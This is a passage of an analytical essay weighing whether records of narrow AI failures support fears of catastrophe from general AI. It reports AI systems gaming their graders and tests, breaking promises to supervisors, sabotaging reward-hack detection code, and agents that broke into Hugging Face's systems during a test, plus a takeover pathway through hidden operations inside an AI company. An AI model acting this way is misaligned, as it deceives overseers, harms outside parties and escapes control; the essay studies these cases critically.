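Williams and Yampolskiy sorted the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database by agency, which allows a rough comparison with the 2019 classification. They found some malicious intent in eight incidents, three of which involved people who manipulated an AI into showing inappropriate content or producing hate speech. Tay fits that description, but the 2019 paper, which Yampolskiy also co-wrote, classified it as accidental.

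Williams and Yampolskiy thought the AI itself could be seen as malicious in two more of the eight. One is a feud between bots that edited Wikipedia. The other is a video game AI that exploited a bug to overpower players, which is apparently the networking bug in *Elite: Dangerous* again. Neither fits the 2019 definition, which concerns only what humans intended. Williams and Yampolskiy also misstate the scheme slightly. They list "innocuous" instead of "intentional" as a grade of agency, and include problem sources as a dimension, although these were in Neumann's table and not among the four dimensions.

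### Which causes would persist in general AI?

A classification of failures can support a prediction about general AI only if it groups them by a cause that would still operate in a more capable system. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker avoid this requirement by describing general AI as a superset of all narrow AIs, which will therefore show all of their failures along with new ones. But a machine can have every ability of the narrow systems without their weaknesses. Siri made its mistake because it interpreted English poorly, and current chatbots handle the same request correctly.

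Scott and Yampolskiy's codes don't isolate such causes. The bear spray incident and the Uber death have identical codes, although a punctured container has little in common with software that ignores a pedestrian. Failures with similar causes can also get different codes. Scott and Yampolskiy blame a lack of suitable training data for photo software that labelled black people as gorillas, and say that AI bias in general often arises from inadequate exposure to diversity. But they code the photo software as negligent and a design fault, and biased hiring and sentencing tools as accidental and a development fault. A researcher who wanted to know whether skewed data would also cause failures in a general AI would have to read the individual cases.

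Scott and Yampolskiy wanted to help people respond to failures and to add risk checks to software development. For those purposes, a project manager needs to know at which stage a fault was introduced and how hard it would have been to prevent. But those answers depend on the people and the project, and are little help in predicting what a more capable machine would do.

Lehman's misspecified fitness functions come closest to what the argument needs, because they fail through a gap between the score and the aim that greater capability doesn't close. Unintended debugging fits nearly as well, though more capable programmers might leave fewer bugs. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's "different, but correlated function" also qualifies, at least where the training doesn't separate the intended rule from the accidental one. Emergent bias is a plausible addition, since people would use a general AI in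 many situations its designers hadn't planned for.

Williams and Yampolskiy instead classify systems by the complexity of their goals. Ordinary software is at level 0 and simple numerical optimisation at level 1. Level 2 systems can pursue subgoals and hack their rewards. Level 3 systems can also seek to improve themselves and hide their goals, and the only examples they give are humans and general AI. Unlike the other schemes, this one puts a recorded kind of failure, reward hacking, on the same scale as the kind feared from general AI. But the scale only ranks systems, and provides no evidence that a system which hacks its reward at level 2 would become dangerous at level 3.

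Counting the cases with a persistent cause would be a useful start, but the 2019 codes don't make that possible. Scott and Yampolskiy's collection includes Starbucks software that fitted shifts to hourly demand and gave workers erratic schedules. The company had optimised a proxy that left out the effect on employees' lives, much as OpenAI's boat collected points instead of finishing the race. The codes for this case record physical and financial harm to individuals, harm to the company's culture, negligence, a trivially preventable fault and a design mistake, but not that the software was optimising the wrong thing.

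## The argument from narrow failures to catastrophe

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker didn't sort their cases by cause before making a forecast from them. They went straight from the timeline to a general rule, and from the rule to a possible threat to humanity's existence, in a few paragraphs. Their argument has four premises:

1. An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X.
2. General AI contains all narrow AIs, so it will fail in all the ways they do, and in new ways as well.
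3. Failures grow more frequent and more severe in proportion to AI's capability.
4. A single failure of a superintelligent system may be final.

They also conclude that engineers can't make such a system completely safe, that a ban on building it wouldn't work, and that narrow AI could provide most of the benefits. In the *Foresight* version, Yampolskiy kept both the forecast of worsening failures and the claim that one failure could be the last.

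### What "eventually fail" implies

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker derive eight predictions from their rule that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X. They predict, for example, that a Mars rover will misjudge its surroundings and fall into a crater, that sarcasm-detection software will confuse sarcastic remarks with sincere ones, and that programs that screen job applicants will be systematically biased and so will hire weak performers. They admit that the rule may seem trivial, but call it "a powerful generalization tool".

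The rule is very hard to get wrong. If a system has the same small chance p of failing every time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of at least one failure in n uses approaches 1 as n grows. A machine that fails on average once in a million uses has a 63% chance of failing in its first million uses and a 99% chance of failing within five million. But the rule also applies to lifts and toasters. It holds both for a joke-writing program that fails half the time and for a lift that sticks once in fifty years, so it can't be used to estimate how often a system will fail.

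The claim that every system eventually fails can be false if the chance of failure keeps shrinking. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of failing in its first year, and engineers halve the risk every year after that. The yearly risks add up to less than 2%, so the system will probably never fail, however long it runs. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker write, "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." Someone who followed this advice with the system above would probably wait forever. No one could ever refute the advice, because a system that has worked so far could still fail later.

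Showing that an AI will fail does not show that the failure will be severe. A joke program fails when nobody laughs. An AI that is supposed to cure a disease can fail in many ways, nearly all of which would only leave the disease uncured. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to be very good at something its designers didn't want, whereas most of the eight predictions describe machines that are bad at their intended tasks.

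The rule supports the argument better if X is "keep a powerful AI under control", since failing at that is dangerous by definition. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker make this argument with their "Fundamental Theorem of Security", which holds that every security system will eventually fail. They support it with a different list, of picked locks, prison escapes, forged signatures and emptied bank vaults. This list is arguably more relevant than the timeline because it involves intelligent opponents looking for a way through. But they offer no proof, so the claim isn't a theorem, and people recovered from all of these failures. They still need to assume that a single failure to control an AI would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

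### Does general AI inherit every failure?

Current chatbots are more general than Siri, and they don't make its ambulance mistake. More capable systems should usually fail less. For example, a chess program that wins every game a weaker program would win, and some others, loses fewer games.

Another example in the timeline is a 2016 entry about a game of Go that a champion-level program lost. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduction to extinction risk, uses Go to make a different point, that within a year programs went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. The lost game came in the middle of that improvement, so it would have been a very poor guide to how later programs would do against people.

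Yampolskiy and Spellchecker are more convincing when they predict that general AI will combine its parts in ways that fail. A program that only reads email can misunderstand an invoice, and a program that only makes payments can pay the wrong amount. An assistant that does both can mistake a fraudulent invoice for a real one and pay it. But an assistant with more abilities could also check the invoice against the order, which neither of the simpler programs could do. Combining abilities adds some failures and removes others, and the premise gives no reason to think the new ones will be catastrophic.

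### Does severity grow with capability?

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, cite Yampolskiy's forecast that failures will become more likely and more serious. They accept the rise but expect it to end. In their view the risk will peak between the first AI that can improve itself and the moment when an AI, or a group of them, gains power over the world. After that it will decline, since a failure in so advanced a system seems unlikely to them. (This is not as comforting as it sounds, because by then people might no longer be in charge.)

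Turchin and Denkenberger also argue that narrow AI could cause a global catastrophe on its own, for example as a computer virus that adapts to many kinds of hardware. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, by contrast, treat the narrow AI failures in their 2016 paper as moderate. The damage from such a virus would depend on how many machines it reached and what they controlled. A few machines would be enough for a catastrophe if they controlled nuclear weapons. The 1983 false alarm fits this argument because it came from a system with very little intelligence that was closely linked to a very large arsenal.

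Greater capability probably increases the worst harm an AI system could cause, since a machine that can't plan can't carry out a harmful plan. But accidents could still become less frequent, just as a taller dam would flood more land if it burst but may be less likely to burst.

This premise is also in tension with the last one. If severity grows in proportion to capability, the first general AIs should fail only a little worse than the best narrow ones, and people would have time to notice and learn. But Yampolskiy and Spellchecker say that safety is a "binary option" for general AI, meaning that people either control it or they don't. That would be a sudden jump in severity, and a record of earlier failures can't show that it's coming.

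### One failure may be final

The timeline gives the least support to the premise the argument depends on most, that people would have only one chance with a superintelligence. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker contrast this with a company whose security fails, which can repair it and try again. They reason that people could not release a superintelligence early to volunteers who report bugs, as software companies do with their products, because a single test run might be the last.

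All sixteen entries on the timeline are failures that people survived. They don't support the premise, but they don't count against it either, since nobody would be left to record a failure that killed everyone. The support has to come from theory. Bensinger and colleagues argue on purely theoretical grounds that AI won't stop at human-level ability, that superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that this would be lethal. Readers who accept that argument don't need examples like the rude chatbot Tay, and such examples won't persuade readers who reject it.

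The premise also makes the timeline harder to justify. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker open their section on AI failures with the warning that those who cannot learn from history are doomed to repeat it, but a few pages later they write that with general AI "learning from failure is not an option". If so, it isn't obvious how anyone should use the sixteen failures in the timeline.

One answer is to learn from failures that people can survive before facing any that they can't. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls situations in which an AI could go rogue and succeed "dangerous inputs". His plan for controlling an AI's motivations begins with making sure that it follows instructions on safe inputs, where going rogue wouldn't work. Everything on the lists happened on safe inputs in this sense, so the cases can help engineers find causes and test remedies. But they can't show whether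 a remedy that works on safe inputs will also work on dangerous ones. Learning from failure is therefore an option only if the lessons carry over, which again depends on why the systems failed.

### The same cause in a stronger system

A better argument starts from the cause of specification gaming. Designers train systems on a proxy for what they want, and a more capable system trained in the same way would be under the same pressure to raise its score and would have more ways to do it. This argument concerns systems that are good at what they do, so it avoids the main weakness of the rule about X.

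*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) made an early version of the argument, which Hadshar (2023) quotes in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*. The 2016 paper argued that reward hacking had appeared in so many different areas that it might be "a deep and general problem" that was likely to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex.

Hadshar also cites a large literature on the same effect among people, in economics, education and healthcare. This may be the best available evidence that the effect would carry over from narrow AI to general AI, because people are general intelligences. A teacher may know that education is about more than exams and still drill a class for the exam if the school rewards exam results. Similarly, a general AI would surely understand its intended aim better than an AI steering a boat in a video game, but it could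 still pursue a proxy instead.

The human cases also show that the damage can be limited. Exam drilling makes schools worse without destroying them, partly because most teachers also care about their pupils and partly because parents and inspectors, who are about as intelligent as the teachers, eventually notice. The main dispute is over whether anything similar would restrain a superintelligence, and the mechanism alone doesn't settle that.

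Paul Christiano has given the most alarming recent version of this argument. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and later helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. At a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). By Field's account, Christiano and his host Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, see the technique as a stopgap because it rewards a model for getting a high score rather than teaching it to help people, and models are learning to game the grading as they become more complex.

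Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems controlling Earth, with nobody, including an American president, able to stop them. He thinks the chance of this within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). In an interview days later, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

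These figures depend on more than reward hacking. Christiano also told Patel that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Reward hacking gives him a reason to expect that such a system would pursue the wrong goals, but he needs a separate forecast to claim that it will exist soon and be too strong to stop.

### One loophole and fifty

Krakovna also used her list of specification gaming cases to argue that closing loopholes one at a time does not scale. People who hear about a single case, she wrote, often respond that the designer could just close the loophole. They are usually right about any one case. OpenAI, for example, could have rewarded its boat for finishing the race. But it is much harder to look at fifty cases and believe that designers would have thought of everything beforehand, even though each loophole seems obvious once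 someone has explained it.

In a hypothetical case where a designer has a 95% chance of spotting each of fifty independent loopholes, the chance of spotting all of them is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Even with a 99% chance of spotting each one, the designer would spot all fifty only about 61% of the time.

Krakovna's fifty loopholes, however, came from dozens of separate projects, most of which had one or two, so the list doesn't show that any single system had fifty. Researchers who found a loophole could also usually close it. The list becomes more relevant if one general system takes over the work of all those narrow ones, because its designers would then have to get every objective right. In this form, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's claim about inheritance is quite plausible, since a general AI could inherit the narrow systems' badly written objectives without inheriting their lack of ability.

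Recent experience at OpenAI gives some support to both sides. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on the test. In its report on the attack, OpenAI wrote that it had patched "a vast majority" of the reward hacks it had observed, but that some still slip through, especially as its training tasks become more complex and its models more capable (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). So patching works on most of the hacks that someone notices, but one hack that got through was enough to cause a serious incident at another company.

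Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the attack, thinks that relying on more secure test environments is a "losing battle". She told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that the agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes if they are still motivated to cheat. Christiano is a little more hopeful about removing the motive. According to Patel's summary, he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single existing approach more than a 50% chance of controlling a superintelligence.

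### Unconvincing stories and broken products

Jeff Kaufman, who had earlier looked into the tank story, complained in *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (2017) of never having seen an example of the risk that seemed believable. The post quotes five:

- an AI that turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories
- an AI that wants more digits of pi and removes humans because they might interfere
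- an AI that looks for a cure for Parkinson's disease by filling the world with robotic laboratories, at great cost to the biosphere
- an AI that reduces cancer with a popular drug that later kills everyone who has taken it, before they can grow old enough to get cancer
- a handwriting machine called Turry that exterminates humanity and covers the planet with neat stacks of marketing notes.

Kaufman wrote that every one of the examples of how AI could cause a catastrophe invites the reply "but why wouldn't you just ...", and that critics who have thought of that reply stop listening. Other threats to humanity's existence don't have this problem, since it is easy to describe what they could do.

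This is a fairly weak objection to the risk itself, because people can be right about a danger and still be bad at making up stories about it, but it is a good objection to arguing by example. All five stories describe a machine that meets its objective without doing what its designers intended, and Krakovna's list, which came out nine months later, showed that real systems do this. But those systems did it in video games, where the results weren't catastrophic. For years, people who wanted to illustrate the danger with a catastrophe had to make one up.

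The attack on Hugging Face has narrowed that gap somewhat. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her account of the rest is much more specific than the Turry story. In it, agents keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company and draw newer models into it. The company hands more and more of its work to these models until they effectively control it, and by then governments and armies may depend on them too. Her account is useful because people could watch for each of these steps.

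Cotra's percentage is harder to interpret. She was comparing the attack with earlier reward hacks on factors such as the number of agents and their level of cooperation, ambition and deception. Being halfway along those scales doesn't mean that a takeover has a 50% chance, and the second half could be much harder than the first, particularly now that companies know what to look for.

A different objection is that if most AI failures involve products that don't work, they are poor evidence for a catastrophe caused by AI that works too well. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that AI products often don't work. It says that companies build them haphazardly and promote them deceptively, and that scholars, journalists and lawmakers then debate whether the products reflect the right values without asking whether they do anything useful. A product that can't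 do its job suggests that AI is less capable than its sellers claim, which is a good reason to regulate the sellers and a slight reason to worry less about superintelligence.

This objection defeats many of the examples in the timeline, including the General Problem Solver and the ambulance joke. It is weak against the boat and the upside-down Lego block, where the learning worked well but the objective was flawed, and weaker still against agents that could break into another company.

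### AI as normal technology

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's case depends on a contrast between AI safety and cybersecurity. A cybersecurity team tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, they write, while AI safety has to make sure there are none. In their essay on AI as a normal technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead recommend treating AI safety like cybersecurity, as a continuous process of finding particular weaknesses and dealing with them, according to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think worries about misaligned AI assume that people will let AI systems act on their own where the stakes are high, which isn't how organisations use safety-critical systems.

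On this view, the lists of failures help people fix problems, as reports of software vulnerabilities do, and people need not fear a final failure as long as they keep limiting what the systems can do.

AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's theses, including the claims that controlling AI is enough even if its goals are wrong, and that policymakers can class some dangers as "speculative risk" and give them less attention. One crux is whether people will always keep AI under tight control in dangerous settings. If they do, a flawed objective leads to a series of repairable accidents, but if competition or convenience leads them to relax that control, the damage might not be repairable.

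The July attack counts somewhat against the reassuring view, because nobody had put the agents in charge of anything important. They were taking an internal test, and they caused harm by getting out of it. However, investigators found out what had happened, and OpenAI then tightened its monitoring and isolation, which is the kind of repair that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. People also got a second chance after a safety mechanism failed on a fairly general system, but they can't take much credit for that, since Forlini reports that the company didn't know about the breach for a week.

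### Hadshar's review, three years on

Hadshar reviewed the evidence more thoroughly than anyone who had only compiled a list, and drew on interviews with six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI, none of whom was a sceptic. Hadshar found strong evidence for specification gaming but no evidence that it had ever been catastrophic.

Hadshar also explained that a catastrophe of this kind is hard to produce because it must meet two conditions. The flaw in the objective must be subtle enough that people still use the system where the stakes are high, and the system's behaviour must then diverge extremely from what they wanted. OpenAI's boat met the second condition, but anyone who watched it for a minute could see that something was wrong. A healthcare program in use in 2019 met the first. It predicted the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how ill they were, and people used it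 because the proxy looked sensible. But unequal access meant that less money was spent on the care of Black patients, so the program rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. The harm was real and unjust, but far short of extinction. Hadshar knew of no case that met both conditions.

The evidence for two related dangers was weaker. One is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. For example, researchers trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right-hand corner, and it learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese. All the examples came from demonstrations rather than systems in use.

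The other danger is power-seeking. In theory, agents with very different goals will often pursue them by the same means, such as gaining resources and access and avoiding being switched off. Hadshar thought the theory was strong, but found demonstrations only in toy environments and no convincing examples in the real world.

That last finding is now out of date. OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to the computers of a company unrelated to their task. This fits the theory even if the agents only wanted a better score, because the theory predicts that agents will seek power as a means to some other end.

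The attack also weakens the condition about deployment. Hadshar assumed that a flawed system would have to seem sound and be deployed before it could do large-scale harm. These agents harmed outsiders while their makers were still testing them, so a flaw may not need to be subtle if the system can escape before anyone has evaluated it.

Hadshar's main conclusion stands. No recorded case of specification gaming has been catastrophic, so there is still no direct evidence that it can be. The attack is also little evidence of goal misgeneralisation, because the agents were pursuing a score that people had set for them. Hadshar ended by saying that failing to rule out an existential risk is itself cause for serious concern. That is reasonable given the stakes, but it concerns how to act under uncertainty and adds nothing to the evidence.

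### How far one case should move a reader

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, helps to separate strong cases from weak ones:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the risk is real ÷ chance of the evidence if it isn't)

Here, "the risk is real" means that general AI built with methods like today's would cause a catastrophe. A reader who gives this a 10% chance puts the odds at 1 to 9. All the numbers in the table are invented.

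| Evidence | Chance if the risk is real | Chance if it isn't | Ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A voice assistant misunderstands a request | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 11% |
| A capable system gets an easy chance to cheat, takes it and hides it | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| The same system gets the chance and doesn't do this | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 5% |

For the voice assistant, the odds rise from 1:9 to 1.1:9, a probability of 1.1 ÷ 10.1, or about 11%. For the cheating system, they rise to 3:9, a probability of 3 ÷ 12, or 25%.

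Most entries in the timeline resemble the voice assistant case. Software has bugs and new products disappoint their users whether or not superintelligence is dangerous, so these failures are barely evidence either way. The networking bug in *Elite: Dangerous*, for example, has a likelihood ratio of effectively 1. Some entries may even have a ratio slightly below 1, because a program that can't understand a simple request seems far from being able to take over.

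Examples of AI systems gaming their objectives in a video game or simulator are probably only slightly stronger evidence. Someone who had never heard of Goodhart's law might learn a lot from the boat example, but someone who already knows that people game exam results and sales targets would expect machines to do it too, whether or not general AI is dangerous.

A case deserves a ratio like 3 if it would be surprising in a world where the problem turns out to be manageable. The system should be capable enough to identify what its designers wanted, and should still pursue the score instead. The case counts for more if the behaviour got past serious attempts to prevent it, the system concealed what it was doing, or the harm reached people outside the experiment. The attack on Hugging Face fits this description, but almost nothing on the lists of 2015 to 2019 does.

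Christiano seems to have had such evidence in mind in Toronto. Wells quotes him as saying that researchers had seen "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad". His remark covers only the chance of seeing these things if something really bad follows. The ratio also depends on the chance of seeing them in a world where nothing very bad follows, which may not be small. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a great deal of time and computing power to use on tasks that might be impossible. Those conditions could provoke an attack even in a world where companies then learn to avoid creating them.

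Adding up cases can also overstate the evidence. If a reader treated each of sixty loopholes as separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the ratios would multiply to about 300 and raise a 10% probability to 97%. That calculation is invalid because the cases aren't independent. They mostly illustrate one fact, that systems exploit bad objectives, and a reader who has accepted it after five cases learns very little from the next fifty-five. A compiler looking for failures would also find plenty whether or not general AI is dangerous, which moves the ratio for the whole list closer to 1.

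Even strong evidence leaves people far apart if they started far apart. With a likelihood ratio of 3, a sceptic at 1% moves to 3%, and someone at 50% moves to 75%. Hadshar's interviewees mostly got their starting points from theory. One agreed that the details of what current AI can do weren't very important to their view, so a list of failures would not be the main reason for such a person's concern.

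Good behaviour has to count as evidence too. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, one important crux in a November 2026 debate between the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil was how relevant it is that current AIs mostly seem pretty nice. A believer in the risk can argue that this niceness hardly matters, since a dangerous AI would also behave nicely until it was strong enough to win. But if dangerous AIs usually behave nicely, bad behaviour is weaker evidence of danger. If the chance of the hidden cheating in the table were 25% in the dangerous world instead of 60%, the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.25, and seeing the cheating would raise the reader's estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to only 12%.

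## Experiments on reward hacking in more capable systems

Researchers can estimate the likelihoods in a Bayesian calculation from experiments instead of inventing them. They can give a system the same chance to cheat hundreds of times, count how often it cheats, and compare that rate with that of a system that differs in one respect.

The one published case of OpenAI's boat circling, for example, doesn't show whether one training run in ten would end that way or nearly all of them. Finding out would require training many agents, including a comparison group rewarded for finishing the race, and changing one thing at a time. If the bigger agents also trained for longer, any difference in behavior could be due to either size or training time.

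The lists left open two questions that matter for general AI: whether gaming increases as systems become more capable, as Krakovna and colleagues expected, and whether a system that has learned a harmless trick goes on to do something worse.

### Stronger agents with the same flawed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made the first systematic attempt to study how reward hacking changes as agents become more capable. They used four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, the Atari game *Riverraid*, and insulin treatment for a diabetic patient. Across these, they wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and paired each with a "true" reward representing what the designer wanted. They trained agents on the proxy and scored them on both rewards. Their main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied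 by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled a car joining a highway from a slip road. It was meant to shorten journeys but was rewarded for the cars' average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones learned to stop on the slip road and never merge.

A hypothetical example shows how stopping can raise the average speed. Suppose ten cars are on the highway and an eleventh is waiting to merge. If it merges, all eleven travel at 25 metres per second. If it stops, the other ten travel at 30 and the average rises to 300 ÷ 11, or about 27 metres per second. Over three kilometres, the ten drivers each save 20 seconds, but the passengers in the eleventh car never reach their destination.

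| Simulation | Flawed proxies | True reward fell in larger networks | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID response | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| *Riverraid* | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The most interesting result is that in four cases the agents' behaviour changed abruptly for the worse once the network passed a certain size. Someone who had studied only the smaller networks would have had little warning. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's argument depends on a jump of this kind, because it moves from failures that grow in proportion to capability to a single final failure. Pan and colleagues showed that such jumps can happen, although the jump they found was from a mild traffic delay to a worse one.

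They also found that agents can exploit a proxy that isn't obviously bad. In most of the cases they checked, the proxy and the true reward rose and fell together, but agents still raised the proxy at the expense of the true reward. They tried several automatic detectors, which compared each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50% and a perfect detector 100%.

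Two of the five bad outcomes are debatable. In the insulin simulation, the larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money, but many patients would prefer the larger networks' plan. In the COVID simulation, the larger network introduced restrictions early, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They marked it down because the public might resent early restrictions.

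The researchers wrote the proxies to be flawed, so five in nine isn't a rate for AI in general either. More capability can make the result worse when a flawed objective stays fixed, but it doesn't always. In *Riverraid*, larger networks rewarded for staying alive and shooting little flew more skilfully and also scored more points in the ordinary game.

### Frontier models in 2025 and 2026

Language models released since late 2024 can explain what a user wants and why cheating would be wrong. This makes their cheating more informative than that of Pan's agents, which had no concept of a commuter.

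METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of several models on software and AI research tasks. OpenAI's o3 gave the clearest examples. METR asked it to write a fast program, and it wrote one that looked up the answer the scoring system had already computed. When METR asked whether this plan matched the user's intention, o3 answered no ten times out of ten.

o3 cheated much more often on some tasks than on others. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's broad set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often (at least 30% of runs) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It eventually cheated in every run of one RE-Bench task. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program there, though the tasks were also harder and the software around the model was different. A list of failures compiled from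 RE-Bench would therefore make o3 look like a habitual cheater, even though a hundred HCAST runs might well include no cheating.

METR also had a human comparison group. It had paid people to attempt the same tasks, with more money for better scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. (People could cheat in simpler ways, for example by starting the clock late, and occasionally did.)

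Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several instructions and counted how often o3's first response included a plan to cheat. According to the figures that Rogero reproduces, it did so in 16 runs with the original prompt and in 19 when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time, so the increase is weak evidence that the request backfired. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 runs.

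These counts include only the cheating that METR found. For one set of runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, METR inspected suspiciously high scores and also had another model read the transcripts. The score check found three cases and the transcript reader found four, with two in common, for a total of five. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate fish populations. Here it gives an estimate of 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 cases, so both methods missed about one. This assumes that the methods' misses were unrelated, so the estimate is too low if both tended to miss subtle cheating.

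It is harder to establish whether newer models cheat more. METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models, but said it hadn't measured this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a year later METR detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any previous public model on METR's usual agent software. Agents from more than one company cheat. In tests for *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both did so explicitly, and Google's Gemini CLI also showed misaligned behaviour.

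The fairest way to compare models is to give them the same problems under the same conditions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this with programming tasks in which one test was wrong, so only a program written to cheat could pass. When a shared record contained no successful cheats, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, cheated 9% of the time, and two versions of the newer GPT-5.6 cheated 17% and 44% of the time. After the models had seen one successful cheat, however, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time and the two newer models 58% and 96%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even after seeing a successful cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

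The most capable models can cheat in ways that older ones couldn't, and some cheat often, but more capable models aren't always more willing to cheat. Training seems to matter too. Claude's clean record doesn't establish which company's models are safer, since another 2026 study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### From harmless tricks to worse behaviour

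Some flaws spread from one model to another but are a nuisance rather than a danger. Rogero describes how a program that OpenAI used to score answers gave higher marks to those that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on these scores learned to mention such creatures, OpenAI fine-tuned new models on the results, and several models ended up fixated on them.

Two studies from 2025 tested whether learning to reward hack leads models to more harmful behavior. For *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues collected more than a thousand examples of an assistant gaming its scoring method on small tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. After they trained four models to imitate these examples, the models gamed new tasks too and preferred less knowledgeable graders. GPT-4.1 also gave harmful answers unrelated to scoring, such as fantasies about setting up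 a dictatorship, although the training examples contained nothing harmful.

Taylor and colleagues trained the models directly to cheat. They called their evidence preliminary and said it needed confirmation on more realistic tasks.

Anthropic's study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) came closer to ordinary training. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues started with a model that had not yet had any safety training and gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because a model could cheat on them. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. In other tests, it was willing to cooperate with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of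 the time.

After ordinary safety training, in which people rate a chatbot's replies, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three measures worked better: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last, which Anthropic calls inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, although the model still cheated at the tasks almost every time.

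That remedy suggests why the problem spreads. The model cheated just as much with permission as without it, so cheating alone can't explain the other misbehaviour. Apparently, a model rewarded for what it interprets as forbidden behaviour becomes more willing to do other forbidden things. Similarly, a child who learns to bluff at poker, where bluffing is allowed, doesn't usually conclude that lying to teachers is fine. The remedy is incomplete, as Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which models trained this way still generalised in undesirable ways.

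This study is better evidence for the argument about general AI than another sixty loopholes would be. It connects the recorded kind of failure to a more worrying kind, and the researchers could remove the supposed cause and see the effect shrink. But Anthropic's researchers made cheating more likely by choosing vulnerable tasks and telling the model about the tricks. The study therefore shows that cheating can lead to the more worrying kind of failure, but not how often this would happen in training designed to prevent it.

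### Learning to please the grader

A model that does whatever its grader rewards looks the same as one that does what its developers want when the grader and the developers agree. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

Researchers fine-tuned copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. In one version, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished at any cost. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish only by breaking the promise.

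The experiments need to swap both preferences. When the researchers changed only one party's preference in early trials, they found that the models assumed everyone else shared it. A model told that the grader liked a certain style of code might then use that style because it expected users to like it too.

They applied the method to versions of o3 saved early and late in a training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training.

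| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader wants the task finished | Promises broken if the grader wants honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
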